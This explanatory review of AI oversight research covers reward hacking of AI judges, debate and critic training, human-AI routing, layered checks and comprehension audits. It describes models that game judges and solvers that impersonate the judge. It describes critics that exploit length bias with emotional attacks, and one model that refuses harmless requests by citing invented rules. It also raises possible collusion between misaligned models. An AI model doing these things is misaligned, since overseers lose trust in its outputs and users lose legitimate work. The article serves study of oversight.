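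After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The reward gap fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the judge was almost at chance on the model's new outputs. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate was not inflated.

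Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time, and its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points. This difference can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right can gain little from this kind of hacking. The danger is greatest on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are also the tasks people find hardest to check.

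The new mistakes also fooled other judges. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 77% of the wrong answers, up from 57%. A panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%, up from 44%. With training on the panel's unanimous verdict, the panel ended up accepting 73% of wrong answers, because the three models missed some of the same errors and the training taught the model to make them.

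Zhou found a remedy that worked well here, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute the answer. When Zhou based the training on answers that the judge had worked out without seeing the model's, the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the audit. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so it was able to check answers and hadn't been doing so. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made a weaker judge's selections worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

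A planted-flaw test might not reveal in advance which judges a model can hack. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores they treated as correct. On a fixed set of outputs, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the large judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But models trained on the 14-billion-parameter judge's scores ended up with high scores from that judge and low scores from the large one. Using larger judges that scored without reasoning delayed this hacking but didn't prevent it.

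Models trained on the reasoning judge's scores did well with both judges, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that banned them, and then praise its own refusal. When asked for an essay on good habits, for example, it cited a made-up rule against writing essays. The large judge gave such answers high scores even after the researchers added instructions meant to counter this tactic. On a public creative writing test with a different judge, GPT-4.1, the same model beat the baseline about 90% of the time.

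### Debate as a training method

Debate changes what the judge sees during training, because a critic tries to expose any flaw before the judge decides. The most encouraging test of this so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), from Google DeepMind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not learn during the experiment. On its own, it solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

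Each debate had three steps:

1. The solver wrote a solution, after reasoning that nobody else could see.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.

The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers compared debate with training the solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the answer key, which the other two methods did not use for rewards.

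| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on the truth, but this was a small gain of two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to one problem as independent.

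The judge's stability matters more. Kenton and colleagues located each peak with the answer key, which a developer training on an uncheckable task wouldn't have. Without a critic, the developer would see the reward go up and keep training past the peak. With debate, stopping late did little harm. They also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 0 for a judge at chance. The correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

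Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

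Slower training may explain some of the stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver's solutions, which would delay both learning and hacking. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, even though side-by-side comparison had made judging easier for the models in *Tampered ML*. Making the solver write numbered steps also led to worse hacking.

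Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. This result is promising for weak judges, but the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters.

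### When the critic hacks the judge

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long messages and won almost every debate. The judge was biased towards long arguments, and the critic exploited this just as a solver would. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A small reward gap may explain the collapse. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right or wrong, a correct solution earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, and the solver has little to learn from. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution the solver has already given.

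Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. These limits also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error fully, so the judge may miss flaws that a longer critique would have made clear. Instructions to be honest could not replace a limit, because the reward favoured attacking correct solutions. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm such solutions, but by late in training it rarely did.

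Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a dishonest critic necessarily a failure, because developers keep only the solver's first answer in deployment and the critic's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible. They were still disappointed that the critic used bold capitals to demand a verdict.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had less success in controlling the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But after about 50 training steps the judge's verdicts got much worse, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the version with two critiques, it first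 agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last message, when the solver could no longer reply. These tactics also misled a stronger judge, though more slowly.

The solver could keep improving because the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns 0.15 points more on average than a wrong one, so training favours it. The solver stops learning only when the critic persuades the judge to reject both equally often.

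Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve and check most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think that is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting each response to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising, so it could win by improving at mathematics.

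This may be part of the answer, but the length of the critiques could matter just as much. The critic in the main DeepMind experiment also spoke last and gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and it dominated until the researchers limited it to 150 words. A limit of 768 tokens allows a critique several times as long. Nobody has run the two setups with the same limit. Wells and colleagues also report a single run of each method and say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the comparison without a critic.

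It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated many outputs and kept those the judge rated highest, which approximates training with less compute. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to hack, but a fixed critic worked about as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, fixed critics did no better than no critic. The methods differ in that choosing among outputs can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, while training can build up new ones.

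### What mathematics with model judges can't show about people

None of these debate experiments began with a judge at chance. The DeepMind judge could solve two-thirds of the problems itself, and even the weakened version could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Each problem also had one correct answer, so a critic could point to a specific wrong step. There may be no such step when the question is how relevant an experiment is to some future system, and it is then much harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues consider moving to such questions the most important open problem.

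People's errors may also differ from a model's. The judge and the solver in these experiments had similar designs and training data, which may have made it unusually easy for the solver to learn what fools the judge. People would probably notice a solver that impersonated the judge in nine outputs out of ten, and they can learn from being fooled, which a frozen model can't. But people get tired, hold false beliefs and take time to read. The model that normally stands in for them during training would add its own errors.

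The critic may also mislead the judge without the developer noticing. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit, they could see accuracy collapse because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would notice a critic that won every debate, but might not notice one that misled the judge only on the hardest questions. Debate also gives a useful signal only if both models are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect them to do so when training starts from a model that isn't already inclined to collude, but warn that two copies of a misaligned model could easily agree to fool the judge.

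They think people should design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while models give the individual verdicts. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues used such a judge, and it gave high marks to a model that had learned to refuse to write essays.

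## Choosing a design and testing it before relying on it

Once a test with planted flaws has shown that the judges do no better than chance on whole outputs, the designer can work through four questions, starting with the checks that depend least on the judges.

1. **Is there an outside check**, such as a test, a proof, a replication or an outcome that arrives in time? If so, use it, and have people confirm that it measures the right thing.
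2. **Do the judges beat chance on the parts?** If so, split the judgement, and look separately for flaws that no part contains.
3. **Is a critic better than the judge at telling good outputs from flawed ones, and can the judge check its objections?** If so, use critique or debate.
4. **Can anyone compare related answers?** If so, use consistency checks or peer prediction to find errors, but don't treat agreement as proof that the answers are right.

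All four questions are worth asking even after one gets a yes, because one method may catch what another misses. For the report concluding that a drug shortens hospital stays, software can rerun the code, and a statistician can check the choice of test. A critic might point out that some patients appear twice. The overseer can also ask the AI in separate sessions for the number of men, the number of women and the total number of patients in the study, and check whether the numbers add up.

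Suppose the report also recommends the drug for hospitals with very different patients. No software can test that, reviewers may do no better than chance on every part of the argument, and a critic's objections may be as hard to judge as the recommendation. If related answers don't help either, the designer has three options. One is to narrow the task, for example by asking only for an analysis of the first hospital's records. Another is to limit what people may do with the output, so that the recommendation can prompt a trial but not change anyone's treatment. The third is to withhold the recommendation, which is safer if people would probably act on it anyway and mistakes would be hard to undo.

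*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for companies that want to deploy AI agents. The company sets a reliability target and lists possible oversight policies. If none of them meets the target, the evidence doesn't support deploying the agent on those terms.

### Dividing cases between people and models

A common plan is to accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other cases to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this plan on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched that verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among people recruited online.

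On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because an 11-point improvement on 280 sentences adds only about 30 correct verdicts. Routing also can't catch mistakes the AI makes with higher confidence, because those sentences never go to a person. The reported accuracies imply that these were about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes.

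Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably slightly too large. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% for people working alone) and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-turn debate, made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority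 vote of people who had seen only the search results and quotations.

Two later studies found that this success does not extend easily to other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception, among other things. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, people answered 49.9% correctly, and the best routing rule reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain over the AI alone, about four more correct answers, from luck. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance, so it couldn't be used to decide which questions to send to a person.

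Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped on some tasks but not on detecting deception, because the AI split up the wrong question. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues separated the possible benefit of routing from the benefit that real routers achieve. The *opportunity* is the share of cases where people are right and the model is wrong, and the *risk* is the share where the model is right and people are wrong. A perfect router would beat the better of the two by

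min(opportunity, risk)

For Anthropic's Sonnet and unaided committees of three people, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of assistance, real routing did 0.3 points worse on average than the better source alone, even though the researchers counted only the routing rule that did best on the test for each combination.

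A large opportunity can also be misleading when judges are at chance. On two-option questions, a coin flip is right on half of a model's mistakes. If the model is wrong 35% of the time, the coin offers an opportunity of 17.5%, more than Shi and colleagues' committees offered. But a router could not use this opportunity, because nothing predicts when the coin will be right. Before building a router, a designer should therefore use questions with known answers to check that people can tell right answers from wrong ones on the cases they would receive, and that the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

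### Beating the deference baseline

Every design should do better than accepting whatever the AI says. Let w be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, k the share of those that the design corrects, and b the share of right answers that it overturns. The design is more accurate than deference if

w × k > (1 − w) × b

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers overturn 2% of its right answers, they must correct more than 18% of its wrong answers for review to improve accuracy. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewers must correct more than 98%. A design that passed testing with last year's model can therefore fail with this year's, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

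Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which often makes little sense. If accepting a flawed output is L times as bad as rejecting a good one, the designer should multiply the left side of the formula by L. The designer should choose L before seeing the results, since almost any reviewer who can tell good outputs from flawed ones even slightly can pass if L is large enough.

Testers should also report k and b separately, because overall accuracy can improve while people correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini split each task into subtasks and filled in most of the answers for people to review. The committees' overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions Gemini got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. Unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed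 plans for unsafe actions, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for committees with two kinds of AI assistance. These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the differences, but an overseer would want to know about them before adopting it.

Estimating k requires a large sample of AI mistakes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a designer needs about 2,000 cases to find 100 mistakes, and the estimate of k will still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A designer can get enough mistakes more easily by planting flaws, as long as they resemble the AI's own.

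The final test also needs new cases. If a designer tries 20 useless designs, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than the baseline, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cheapest policy that meets the target on one set of cases, then testing it unchanged on another set.

The researchers applied the procedure to 16 AI systems that answered questions about hospital records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. These review percentages depend on how accurate the designer assumes reviewers are.

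### Adding a second check

Suppose a critic reads the 1,000 reports, catches 60 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Overall, 10% of the reports are flawed, compared with 40% of the 150 flagged reports and just under 5% of the 850 others.

Rejecting every flagged report would give the right result for 87% of reports, below the deference baseline of 90%. But the critic catches 60 flaws and raises 90 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed flaw does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If someone competent can review the 150 flagged reports, a false alarm takes only the time needed to clear a sound report.

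The next case adds a second check with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a report is held back if either check flags it. The result depends on how often the two checks make the same errors. For partly shared errors, the table uses a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among AI judges.

| Second check | Flawed reports that slip through (of 100) | Sound reports held back (of 900) | Flawed share of accepted reports |
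|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |
| Independent errors | 16 | 171 | 2.1% |
| Partly shared errors | 25 | 139 | 3.2% |
| Identical errors | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |

When both checks make the same errors, the second catches nothing new and does harm if it makes people more confident. Both checks accepted the same 850 reports, of which 40 are flawed, but someone who assumed the checks' errors were independent would expect only 16 to be.

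A designer can detect shared blind spots by running both checks on the same planted flaws and counting how many both miss. If each misses 40% and their errors are independent, both should miss about 16 out of 100. A count of 25 suggests they share some blind spots, and a count near 40 means the second check adds almost nothing. Checks that use different evidence are more likely to fail on different reports. For example, rerunning a report's code can expose a false number that a critic reading the text would miss.

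The designer could instead hold back only the reports that both checks flag. If the checks' errors are independent, this holds back 36 flawed reports and 9 sound ones, so 80% of the reports held back are flawed, but 64 flawed reports are accepted. This makes sense if reviewers have very little time and missed flaws do little harm. In either arrangement, experts can review a random sample of the accepted reports to check whether the estimate of missed flaws is realistic.

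### Signs of failure and reasons to test again

A design that passes its test can still fail later, because the AI, the judges and the tasks all change. Most warning signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly everything, or spend less time on longer outputs | They have stopped checking | The AI has improved |
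| Reviewers catch fewer planted flaws | They have lost skill or attention | The new planted flaws are harder |
| Two checks agree more and more often | They now miss the same flaws | There are fewer flaws to find |
| Approval rises but outcomes don't improve | The AI has learned what the judge likes | The outcomes haven't arrived yet |
| The critic wins nearly every dispute | It exploits a weakness in the judge | The outputs have got worse |

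Designers can often tell these explanations apart by planting flaws of known difficulty in the work reviewers normally check. If reviewers accept more work overall but still catch the planted flaws, the AI has probably improved.

Public software projects show some evidence of the first sign. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measured how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes that showed evidence of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments could mean the code needed less criticism, but reviewers also had far more code to read.

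Designers should retest the judges whenever the AI, the critic, the instructions or what reviewers see on the screen changes, and whenever a new kind of task arrives. They should also retest when a model is trained on the judges' verdicts and when any serious flaw gets past every check.

A design should also be tested again when its judges improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with people who had become more practised, individuals working alone averaged 82.7% accuracy on the whole set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the search evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than working alone. Routing by confidence still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy.

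### What AI companies do in practice

The October 2026 finding was that no leading AI laboratory had a documented scalable oversight protocol in production. This still appears to be true of debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents reliable, says it is too early even to rank such methods for agents in production.

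The finding is too broad if simple critique counts as scalable oversight. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring AI critics into the process people use to rate its models' outputs. By late 2025, an AI critic was reviewing every proposed code change inside OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). In a talk of the same title, Trębacz called this "scalable oversight in practice".

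Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments, so it clearly finds things they consider worth fixing. This doesn't show how many bugs it misses. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a critic that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making only if

P(right) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

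This is sensible for everyday bugs, but a developer worried about sabotage might want a critic that raises more doubtful cases.

The programmers need less help than judges who do no better than chance, since they can run the code and often know what it should do. Even so, Trębacz recalled several occasions when a comment looked wrong and only an hour of investigation showed that it was right. The critic also uses the same underlying model as OpenAI's code-writing AI, so both may miss the same errors. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how programmers respond to comments on AI-written and human-written changes. Programmers made a change after 46% of comments on AI-written code and 53% of comments on human-written code, which the researchers interpret as similar effectiveness.

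Elsewhere, people judge only a tiny part of what AI systems do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these records, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. However good the reviewers are, what they catch depends mostly on which records the AI systems pass on.

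Outside investigators face the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence and still had doubts about whether the AI had told them the truth.

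### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI-written research understand it. Independent auditors inside the company would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of up to about ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The participants could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers.

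For every important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to give an adequate explanation. The standard would be higher for the design, the code and the reasons for decisions than for the results. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general often can't.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would face no punishment, so they would have less reason to bluff.

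Auditors could check only a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposed pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting setup. No company has yet tried such a pilot, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade.

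An audit of this kind could reveal that reviewers are approving work they can't explain, which a record of their approvals wouldn't show. But a team can understand a piece of research without being able to find what is wrong with it. Under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team could explain a flawed experiment perfectly and pass. Auditors could partly test for this by planting a flaw in a copy of the team's own work and asking the team to find it.
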